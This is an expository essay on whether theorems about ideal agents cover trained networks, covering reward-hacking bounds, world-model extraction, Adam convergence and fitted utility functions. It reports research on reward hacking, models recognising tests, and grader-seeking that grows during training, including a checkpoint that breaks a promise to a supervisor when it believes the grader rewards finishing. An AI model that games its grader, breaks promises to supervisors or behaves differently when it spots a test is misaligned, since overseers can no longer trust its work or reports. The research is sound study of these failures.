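The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to state-action pairs differ from the base policy's. To compute it, one divides the new policy's visit frequency for each pair by the base policy's, averages these ratios over the new policy's visits, and subtracts 1.

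The bound follows from measuring both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under that policy. A new policy can shift the remainder's average by at most √χ², so the remainder can contribute at most √(1 − r²)·√χ² to the proxy gain. Subtracting this amount from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the bound.

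If the base policy picks each of the three actions equally often, r is 0.87. Always taking the third action has a χ² of 2, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.67. The actual gain is 1. If we add a fourth action with a proxy value of 10 and a true value of −100, and the base policy takes it once in a million choices, the correlation only falls to 0.86, but the best policy for the proxy now always takes the fourth action. The bound does not guarantee a true gain for this policy, because the proxy gain is 20.5 standard deviations and the penalty is 516. The KL divergence between the two policies is only about 20 bits, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer χ². If the base policy never took the fourth action, the theorem would not apply to a policy that did.

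### The experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting time. Cars trained on the proxy alone blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which sped up the traffic already on the road. Of the other four proxies, one left out the political cost of pandemic measures, one put the cost of insulin ahead of a patient's health, one came from a small model of human preferences, and one rewarded a gardening robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato plant looked watered.

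These are the median true rewards over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
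| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in all five cases, so the definition captures them all. The usual method for chatbots is a KL penalty on actions, which for them is equivalent to penalising changes in the states visited. The two penalties differ elsewhere. For example, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions, but it can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

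The χ² penalty on visits closed roughly 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. A KL penalty on the states visited scored better there, at −10.24. These figures are for the best penalty strength tried, which someone without the true reward couldn't have picked in the same way. The chatbot's "true" reward was a larger preference model, which could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

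### A better concept with some cases left out

Part of this redefinition is monster-barring. A proxy that is the exact negative of the true reward is about as harmful as a reward can be, but Laidlaw and colleagues say that optimising it is arguably not reward hacking, because it was never a reasonable proxy. A sign error like the one in Carey's robot could therefore cause a disaster without counting as reward hacking. This exclusion matters little, since people can rate a sample of the base policy's behaviour and see that the proxy's correlation with the true reward is negative.

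The threshold leaves out harder cases. If the base policy earns 4, and training raises the true reward to 10 before it collapses to 5, this is not hacking under the definition. The same may be true of an agent that does far more useful work than its base policy but falsifies some results. Such failures seem likely to matter more as agents improve on their base policies. The definition also does not distinguish a policy slightly worse than the base from a catastrophic one.

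Correlation under the base policy also doesn't determine what happens under strong optimisation. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results showing that selecting for ever higher proxy scores continues to help if extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the proxy's error. If they are more common in the error, the correlation can fall to zero or turn negative. The χ² penalty accounts for this by growing as the policy moves away from the base. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition by training a policy against every proxy sufficiently correlated with the true reward, rather than just one.

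The condition that visit counts must not all lie on one line does best on the four tests and is plain lemma-incorporation. It comes from the miscounted step, and anyone can check it from the visit counts. The 2026 paper labels the theorem as corrected, and the condition explains why two policies are too few. The restriction to finite sets also passes, though it applies to trained networks only in a form that is useless to their designers. The tolerance for small reversals comes from a known bound on prediction error, and the stricter standard was withdrawn openly, but the tolerance's condition is hard to check outside small models.

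The correlation-based definition is a mixed success. Its main condition comes from an observation about how designers choose proxies rather than from a step in the earlier proof, although the new proof did turn out to need the χ² penalty. People can estimate the correlation without first optimising anything. The paper openly presents the definition as new in its subtitle, and the bound applies to continuous policies that the finite theorem could not usefully cover. These advantages make the definition better for deciding whether to replace a known policy with an optimised one. However, a developer who reports "no reward hacking" in this sense has shown only that the new policy is no worse than the old one on average.

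## When a theorem about ideal agents covers a trained network

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound on reward hacking applies to any policy if we can estimate its divergence from a base policy. Theorems about ideal agents are harder to apply, but they can bear on a trained network in three ways.

### Three routes to coverage

On the first route, the network meets the theorem's conditions exactly, so the conclusion follows. Someone must show that this particular network meets them. An engineer can check conditions on the hardware or architecture, such as finite precision, from the design. But no finite number of tests will show that a network meets a condition on its behaviour in every situation, such as optimality.

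The second route applies to a network that nearly meets the theorem's conditions. It requires a measurement of how far the network falls short and a proof that a shortfall of that size changes the conclusion by no more than a stated amount. The measurement and the proof must define the shortfall in the same way. Nayebi's corrigibility theorem, for example, requires a limit on the worst error in the robot's learned score, so a small average error is not enough.

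The third route is to accept that the network doesn't meet the theorem's conditions but argue that training pushes networks towards them. Grace's argument that agents are under pressure to become coherent is an example. The evidence has to come from training. It should show that the gap between the network and the conditions shrinks in the situations people care about, and by how much. It should also show that the theorem's conclusion starts to hold before the gap closes completely, since it may never close.

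### Why "nearly optimal" needs a bound

Suppose that keeping its options open is worth 10.00 to an agent, and shutting down is worth 9.95. An optimal policy keeps the options open. A policy that may fall 0.05 short of the best score can do either, so a theorem about optimal policies doesn't predict which it will do. Even if it shuts down every time, it gets 99.5% of the best possible score, which most developers would be happy with.

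A bound restores the prediction when the options are further apart. If the better option is ahead by g and the policy falls short of optimal by at most ε on average, the policy takes the worse option with probability at most ε/g. With ε at 0.05, the bound is 10% when g is 0.5, but it rises to 100% when g is 0.05 and so rules out nothing.

The same reasoning gives a tolerant version of the earlier example in which a patient agent chooses between shutdown and a junction that leads to a library or a garden. Draw the three rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Continuing beats stopping by more than ε with probability

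2/3 − ε + ε³/3.

With ε = 0.1, a policy that never randomises must continue for 57% of reward functions, must stop for 24%, and can do either for the other 19%. It must continue for a majority of reward functions as long as ε is below about 0.17. This result is weaker than the original theorem because it concerns an average over one distribution rather than every orbit, but it gives a number that researchers could compare with a measurement.

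Testers have to take that measurement at the choice itself. Suppose the off switch matters in only one run out of 1,000, and the wrong choice in that run lowers the score by 10. A policy that always chooses wrongly loses an average of 0.01 per run, so a tester who tolerates an average loss of 0.05 will pass it.

### A theorem that allows for failure

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) allowed for the shortfall in their theorem from the start. They wanted to settle an old dispute about whether a capable agent needs an internal model of its environment or can manage with well-trained reactions. Informally, they claim that any agent able to carry out a wide enough range of multi-step tasks must have learned to predict its environment.

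The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent sees the current state. There are at least two actions, and the probability p that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ doesn't change over time. A world model here means an estimate of each of these transition probabilities.

The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. They can be combined into sequences, and a goal can include alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

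The agent doesn't have to be optimal. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible probability of success.

The failure rate δ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with δ = 0.35 achieves each goal at least 65% as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent is deterministic, so it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

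To extract p, they offer the agent a bet. The agent must try action a in state s a fixed number of times, returning to s after each attempt. Before it starts, it commits itself with its first move. One first move commits it to reaching s′ at most k times, and another to reaching s′ more than k times. The agent's skill can't change how often s′ comes up, so the bet comes down to which result is likelier. If p is 0.3 and there are ten attempts, the best possible chances of success are:

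| k | At most k times | More than k times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

An optimal agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 2 and switches at k = 3. Dividing the switching point by the number of attempts gives 3/10, which is p. An observer who sees only the agent's first moves can therefore work out p without watching any transitions.

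An agent with δ = 0.35 has to switch at exactly the same point. Switching at 2 would give it a 0.38 chance of success, when it needs at least 65% of 0.62, or 0.40. With 100 attempts, the same agent could switch at 29, 30 or 31. In general, the error satisfies

|estimate − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The depth n is one more than twice the number of attempts. The bound shrinks as the agent masters deeper goals, even if it often fails. For p = 1/2, the bound falls to 0.05 at a depth of 201 if the agent is optimal, and at 2,001 if it succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent. When δ is small and n is large, the error is of the order of δ/√n + 1/n.

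The method works poorly for rare transitions. If p is 0.001, an optimal agent tested with 100 attempts switches immediately, and the estimate of p is 0. The agent could believe that the transition is impossible and still pass all of these tests, which is worrying if the rare outcome is an accident.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the theorem needs goals with more than one step. An agent whose goals concern only the next step can be optimal without its choices revealing any transition probability. If all actions have the same effects, for instance, every choice is optimal.

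A tester can check the condition without knowing p. The best chance of success can't exceed 1, so a deterministic agent that wins each bet at least 45% of the time has a δ of at most 0.55. At depth 201, this limits the error to 0.075. The proof uses only these bets, about one for each value of k, although the theorem as stated requires competence at all goals up to the given depth. But an environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions, and testing them all at this depth takes about 200,000 bets.

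Richens and colleagues ran their experiment in an environment of that size. They trained each agent on 500 to 10,000 random steps and tested ten agents for each amount of experience, using a simpler set of bets. The average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents on the shallowest goals to 0.031 for the most experienced agents on deep ones.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about any agent. The extraction still worked, and Richens and colleagues conclude that a low *average* failure rate may be enough for it to work.

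However, each agent planned with an explicit model of the environment and was not a neural network trained by trial and error. The experiment therefore shows that an agent's explicit model can be recovered from its bets, but doesn't test whether a network without an explicit model has acquired an implicit one. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own models. Over 10,000 steps, an agent sees each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times, and a frequency near 0.2 estimated from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03.

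The theorem improves greatly on its predecessor, the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people cite for the claim that whatever controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem shows only, under strong assumptions, that the controller is deterministic, and that a controller which always does the same thing would count as a "model". They also contrast their result with theorems like Savage's, which derive an agent's beliefs from axioms about its preferences. Those beliefs may have nothing to do with the real environment. Their theorem instead relies on competence at tasks, which people can measure and which ties the extracted probabilities to the true ones.

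Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Coin-tossers, blind agents and long chains

The summary in the paper's introduction covers "any agent" that satisfies the failure bound. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes a counterexample to this summary. The agent tosses a coin to choose its first move and then carries out the attempts. Whatever k is, it wins half of its bets, and since no agent can win more than all of them, its δ is at most 1/2. Its behaviour reveals nothing about p. The theorem still holds because it assumes a deterministic agent, but language models usually choose their words partly at random.

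Cifuentes drops the assumption and instead requires δ to be below 1/2. This is lemma-incorporation because the proof needs the agent to favour the more likely result, and any δ below 1/2 guarantees that it does when the odds are uneven enough. But the new condition is harder to check, because near the switching point even the best agent wins only about half its bets, so counting wins no longer distinguishes a knowledgeable agent from one that guesses at random.

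Cifuentes extends the result to agents with limited senses and proves that it holds even if the agent can't tell the states apart at all. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required attempts, so if it makes the right first move, it can win the bets as often as an agent that sees everything. It may never know that it has won. The bets therefore test the agent's knowledge of odds but hardly test its ability to navigate. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true states, and that a penalty for taking too long might also make it false.

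This explains an apparent conflict with *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), which states that competence under partial observation does not by itself reveal the transition probabilities. Nayebi's tests concern observations, and different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. Competence then requires a memory that separates situations whenever the tests depend on the difference. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) goes further by withholding the task from the agent, so any knowledge of the environment has to be in the agent's memory.

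Nayebi also proves what the 2025 experiment suggested. Let δ̄ be the average failure rate over all the bets, with m attempts in each. One version of the bound is

average error ≤ 1.73/√m + 1.5·δ̄, plus a term that shrinks like 1/m.

This version covers agents that randomise, and its bound is no longer useless when an agent fails completely on some goals. But the conclusion is also an average, so an agent can get one of 2,000 transitions entirely wrong and add only 0.0005 to the average error.

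Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the worst-case condition in *World Models in Pieces*. They consider deterministic agents that choose actions from the current state and the goal alone. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 it does worse than δ allows on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. They conclude that looking for guarantees that hold uniformly over all goals is futile.

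That verdict is too strong for the 2025 theorem, which fixes the depth in advance. But it does undermine the remark that any δ below 1 gives an accurate model if n is large enough, because δ may rise with n. Suppose each link in the chain lowers an agent's success rate, relative to the best possible, by another 1%. At depth 100 the agent succeeds 37% as often as it could, and at depth 500 less than 1% as often. For p = 1/2, the guaranteed error bound reaches its minimum of 0.12 at a depth of about 100, then grows.

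Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time. Their bound falls faster as the number of attempts grows, but it levels off, at about 0.03 when δ is 0.1 and p is 1/2. They tested the method in a maze with 625 positions. The agent fetched a key and opened a door when these were placed at certified transitions, but it often went round in circles when a pen and paper were placed at uncertified ones.

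But the certificate requires the true value of p, or a very good estimate. Anyone who has that can subtract it from the agent's estimate and doesn't need a bound on the difference. Lu and colleagues suggest getting p from a simulator or logged data, and hope to remove the requirement in future work.

### Adam and the order of two choices

A dispute about training itself shows how a restriction can leave a theorem fully relevant. Adam is the algorithm that most developers use to adjust a network's parameters. At each step it computes the gradient g, which gives the direction and steepness of the error, and updates two running averages before moving the parameter x:

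m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

x ← x − η·m/√v

The step size is η. The settings β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the closer they are to 1, the longer old gradients affect the averages. Kingma and Ba, who invented Adam, published a proof in 2014 that it converges.

Reddi, Kale and Kumar refuted Adam's convergence theorem in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2018). In their counterexample, x lies between −1 and 1, and the gradient is C once in every C steps and −1 the rest of the time. The gradients add up to +1 per cycle, so the minimum is at −1. But the large gradient also increases v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, which shrinks the step toward the minimum. As v decays, the small gradients move x away from the minimum in increasingly large steps.

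Whether they win depends on both C and β₂. With β₁ = 0, and once the averages have settled, x moves these distances per cycle, in multiples of η:

| β₂ | Large gradient once in | Towards the minimum | Away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 2.48 | 2.87 |
| 0.999 | 10 steps | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| 0.999 | 100 steps | 9.71 | 9.86 |

Raising β₂ to 0.999 fixes the first failure, but Adam fails again if the large gradient is made rarer. Reddi, Kale and Kumar proved that for any settings with β₁ < √β₂, there is some problem on which Adam fails. The usual settings all satisfy that inequality, including the default (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999) and those common for large language models (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95). Developers kept using these settings and got good results.

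Reddi, Kale and Kumar also proposed AMSGrad, a modified algorithm that never lets v decrease. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, then found that its convergence proof was faulty too. Like Adam's original proof, it treated settings that can differ as if they were equal. AMSGrad now has a sound guarantee, but according to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026), people still seem to use Adam more.

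Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, traced the conflict to the order of two choices. In the counterexample, the settings are fixed first and the problem is then chosen to make them fail. Developers start with a problem (their data and their network) and then choose the settings. For a fixed problem, Zhang and colleagues proved that Adam converges if β₂ is above a threshold that depends on the problem and β₁ is below √β₂. Because the threshold varies between problems, this result is consistent with every setting failing on some problem.

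*Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a journal version, simplifies the proof and draws practical advice from it. Because the threshold for β₂ rises as batches get smaller, the paper recommends raising β₂ when training is unstable, and raising it further for small batches. The second half of the theorem is that Adam can diverge to infinity if β₂ is too low. Zhang and colleagues tried 2,500 combinations of settings on two standard image datasets. High values of β₂ gave low error for almost any β₁, while the error was 1.4 times as large in a region where both were low.

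This restriction was a minor burden for practitioners, because they already used a large β₂, and anyone who doesn't can meet the condition by changing that one setting. It also came from the proof, which requires a large β₂ to keep v steady and predictable. Papers in this literature often assume bounded gradients instead, but that would have been a poor choice here, since it rules out in advance the divergence that the theorem should help identify.

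The theorem still doesn't fully cover real training runs. It assumes that gradients change smoothly, which is not strictly true of many networks, and nobody knows the exact threshold for a real run. When different batches give conflicting gradients, Adam converges only to the neighbourhood of a point where the average gradient is zero. The theorem also concerns only whether training settles down, not what the network has learned.

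### The defence of idealised theorems

Theorists who study ideal agents can reply that it is too narrow to judge a theorem only by whether it covers a trained network. Few engineers would discard a safety proof because it assumed Newtonian physics, and with small corrections, results about idealised computers describe real ones well.

One part of this defence is that idealised theorems guide design. Engineers can use the conditions on the off-switch game to decide which faults to look for, and the Adam theorem to identify a setting to change. This seems right even if no existing network meets the conditions, as long as designers can move a system closer to them and doing so helps. Getting closer doesn't always help. In one variant of Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, giving the human more information made the best robot ask less often.

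A theorem that limits how well an ideal agent can perform also applies to trained networks. If the best possible agent can't win a bet more than 65% of the time, no trained network can either, however it works inside. A theorem about how optimal agents behave, such as "optimal agents avoid shutdown", doesn't carry over in this way, because a network can score almost as well by behaving differently.

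The defence's most ambitious claim is that more capable systems will come to resemble the ideal. The library-and-garden calculation gives this some support, because the share of reward functions for which the agent must continue rises smoothly to two-thirds as ε shrinks to zero. But ε has to shrink at the choice in question, and better average scores don't guarantee that. Developers also give more capable agents longer tasks. An agent that has halved its failures per step may get a task twice as long, so its chance of finishing hardly changes. And for some theorems, such as those about the off-switch game, systems move further from the ideal as they become more capable.

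Critics can add that engineers often succeed without theory, and sometimes despite it. Anyone who had taken the 2018 result as practical advice would have abandoned a method that worked. The theorem was true, but people read "some problem defeats these settings" as a warning about their own problem. Theorems about ideal agents are easy to misread in the same way, and the mistake is harder to correct where nobody can check with the equivalent of 2,500 training runs.

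Defenders reasonably reply to this last point that tests cover only the situations someone thought to try, and people most want a guarantee for the ones nobody tried. A theorem can supply that guarantee only if its conditions still hold in those situations, and the theorem itself can't provide evidence that they do.

### Signs that a restriction has drained a theorem

The first two routes suggest what to check in a theorem that has been revised several times. If no known network meets its conditions, the first route can't be used for now. If nobody can check whether a network meets them, the first route can't be used for future networks either, and neither can the second, which requires measuring how far a network falls short. Without an error bound, that measurement wouldn't help, because nobody could say how a small shortfall affects the conclusion.

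| Theorem | Does a known system qualify? | Can someone check? | Is there an error bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown | No network of practical interest | Only in small environments | Not in the theorem |
| World models, from competence at every goal | None of the agents in the experiment | In small environments, if the agent is deterministic | Yes, while δ is below 1 |
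| World models, from average competence | Yes, since every agent has an average | By sampling, where the best possible score is known | Yes, for the average error |
| Adam, with settings chosen for the problem | Probably, with a high enough β₂ | Indirectly, by trying different settings | Yes, a neighbourhood |

One sign alone is not serious. No agent in the 2025 experiment met the worst-case condition, but the theorem already had an error bound, and within a year Nayebi found a version that suited such agents better. The theorem about optimal policies shows all three signs for large trained networks, and this is the best reason to prefer Turner and Tadepalli's version, which replaces optimality with retargetability.

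An error bound can also be uninformative, as Nayebi's bound on corrigibility is over many rounds. To be useful, a bound has to rule something out at the error rates people actually measure.

When all three signs are present, only the third route is left, and the theorem describes a possible outcome of training. Whether training produces that outcome is an empirical question. Researchers have started to investigate it by measuring how consistent current models' preferences are and observing what the models do when someone tries to shut them down.

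## Whether trained networks meet the theorems' conditions

The theorems about power-seeking, coherence and shutdown often assume that the agent optimises a reward and that its preferences are complete and coherent. By 2026 researchers had tested trained networks for both conditions, mostly indirectly.

"Optimises its reward" can mean that a network earns the best possible score, whatever happens inside it, which is all that the theorem about optimal policies requires. It can also mean that the network has the score as its goal, and so will pursue it in situations that training never covered. A network can earn a perfect score through well-drilled habits without having that goal, and a network that has the goal can be bad at achieving it.

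### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

Turner published his theorem about optimal policies in 2021, then argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents usually don't pursue reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts litter in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to the bin, such as a habit of grabbing things that look like litter, even if the robot has never thought about the button. If it later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but a robot that aims to clear up litter has a reason not to, because that would only train it to press buttons.

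Some learning algorithms have been proven to reach an optimal policy under certain conditions. Value iteration, for instance, estimates how good each state is and repeatedly passes that estimate back to neighbouring states, so a large enough reward eventually attracts the agent from any distance. Turner objects that the conditions of such proofs fail outside toy problems. If they held for people, anyone would cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. An agent that explored by trying every action would soon kill itself.

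Turner argues that when developers select for high reward, they select just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red things as much as it favours agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but people ended up caring about many other things.

The argument undermines the power-seeking theorems less than one might expect, because they require only that an agent be optimal for *some* reward function. A robot that did everything possible to clear up litter would qualify. But if Turner is right, nobody can find that function by reading the training code. Training may also produce a set of habits for different situations, in which case the only reward function that fits the network may be a list of what it does.

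Some critics thought the essay's title blurred the distinction between the training algorithm and the trained policy, since the algorithm does search for policies with high reward, whatever goals those policies have. Turner can accept this, because his claim was about the trained policy. Others complained that the argument covers only some kinds of learning. A note he added in 2023 limits it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's action probabilities directly instead of planning with a model of the environment. This restriction is significant, but developers use such methods on language models.

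Pretraining is a bigger problem for the argument. The litter robot receives its first rewards before it has any concept of reward, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But pretraining exposes a language model to text about tests, graders and reward functions before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged in the 2022 essay that pretraining changes the starting point in a way he had not analysed, and he has since become less sceptical of reward-seeking for this reason. Training on many kinds of task also favours reward-seeking, because a habit of working out what the grader checks helps with nearly all of them, while a habit of recognising litter helps with only one.

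### Models that follow the grader

A grader is the program that scores a model's outputs during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that pursues its approval behaves just like one that pursues the developers' intentions. Reward hacking isn't clear evidence that a model pursues the grader's approval, because a model that writes the expected answers into its code may have learned only one narrow trick. Telling a model what the grader likes and watching what it does is also inconclusive, because capable models may recognise the set-up as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style.

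In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed models' beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on about 9,000 invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned, for example, that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wants single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the grader's preference is affecting the model's behavior more than leadership's is. An earlier design changed the model's beliefs about only one party's preferences, and it failed because the model generalized those preferences to everyone else.

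To check the method, they trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved copies) from the run in which OpenAI trained its o3 model for capability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, whether the rival was the leadership, the users or a fictional European law. Their choices between those rivals changed much less. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

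In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The last column comes closer to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. The late checkpoint believed that the leadership wanted the task finished, and it could have finished it, but it usually didn't when it believed that honesty would score better. The invented documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, which would lower both rates, but this does not explain why the gap between the two rates is much wider at the late checkpoint.

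Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained until they learned to cheat on coding tests. When choosing between two styles of code, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

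The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. When the method finds nothing, the model may have failed to recall the invented documents. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The second kind is not a reward optimiser, although it behaves like one while a grader is present.

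Evidence about newer models comes mainly from developers' own reports, which Højmark and colleagues review. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. In June it reported that such unspoken reasoning increased during the training of Claude Fable 5. Steering the model away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. That month METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

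Even so, none of these models is optimal. A model that followed the grader perfectly would break the promise every time in one condition and never in the other, and its coding style would shift by 100 points. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) measured the shortfall directly in small gridworlds, where the best possible score is known. They trained neural networks for 100 million steps to collect coins. When tested in new gridworlds, the networks earned 64% or 67% of the coin value available in the time they took, depending on the training algorithm.

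Trained networks therefore do not meet the conditions of theorems that require an exactly optimal policy for the training reward. They could still be optimal for some other reward function, but nobody has identified one that does more than redescribe their behaviour. Current evidence does not show whether networks meet the conditions of theorems about agents that have reward as their goal. The o3 checkpoints moved closer to meeting them, at least on coding tasks, but these experiments do not show that reward is the main goal of any released model.

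If later models do enter that domain, the power-seeking theorems will be less useful for predicting their behavior. The theorems count reward functions because nobody knows which one an agent will have. If a model pursued its grader's approval, people could instead ask directly whether avoiding shutdown would win that approval.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Coherence theorems require preferences, and researchers usually measure a language model's preferences by asking it questions. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed a model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the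 order of the options.

They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(0) is one half, so equal averages predict an even split, and the further apart the averages are, relative to the spreads, the more one-sided the choice. If the fitted function also predicts the model's choices between pairs that were not used in the fitting, a single ranking describes the model well.

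The 23 models ranged from ones with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The larger the model, the more accurately the fitted utilities predicted its choices. The largest models ranked three random outcomes in a circle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for a model choosing at random. As models became more capable, the utility they assigned to a lottery also came closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

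*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fit on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored about the same as the others at 93.6%, so the improvement with scale may have levelled off. The fitted rankings predicted the models' answers well but failed to work as incentives in tests of the models' behaviour. The theorems are about what an agent will give up to get what it prefers, and a ranking that predicts only answers to questionnaires is weak evidence of this.

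More coherent preferences also did not come with a general preference for power. Mazeika and colleagues labelled outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Larger models ranked coercive power lower, while their moderate preference for other kinds of power did not change with scale. However, larger models also gave lower rankings to outcomes in which their own values changed. These results also come from stated choices, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that the results don't show current models resisting such changes.

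### Changing the wording, order or format

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities stayed stable under superficial changes. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options and inserted the questions into long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed strongly correlated throughout. That is reassuring, but a list that includes both a kayak and an asteroid strike will produce high correlations even if the models' choices between outcomes of similar value change. *Alignment Revisited* (June 2025) used more demanding changes. It compared the preferences that models state with the choices they make in rewritten scenarios, for example when a medical programme is no longer described in terms of the people it saves.

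The order of the options visibly affects close choices. GPT-4o often picks whichever option is labelled "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whichever is labelled "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because the utility function fits much better when they average over both orders. This is plausible, but, much like monster-adjustment, it uses the good fit to explain away some of the evidence against a good fit. A model that chose carelessly on hard questions would produce the same pattern.

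Later papers are more doubtful that one ranking is enough. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026) cites work showing that models' judgements depend on the order of the options, how the question is asked and its surface form. It also cites evidence that models acting as judges produce cycles, so the final ranking depends on which competitor is the baseline. It proposes that a single model's repeated choices reflect several rankings rather than one.

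In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (August 2026) asked models for amounts of money instead of choices. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. They concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. But the models were estimating what a person would pay, and a model can be inconsistent about someone else's preferences without having inconsistent preferences of its own.

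### Why forced choices can't show completeness

Even a perfect fit would not show whether a model's preferences are complete, because the model must answer "A" or "B" even when it can't rank the options. If it always picks "A" on a hard question, averaging over both orders of the options gives a score of 50–50, whether the model is indifferent or has a preferential gap.

The fitted function can even reproduce a gap, which no ordinary utility function can. Suppose a model, like Thornley's agent, always prefers A+ to A but tosses a coin between B and either of them. Give A an average utility of 0, A+ an average of 1 and B an average of 0.5, with spreads of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The formula then predicts that A+ practically always beats A. Because B's spread is so large, it also predicts that every choice involving B splits 52 to 48, so the gap would not show up as a poor fit.

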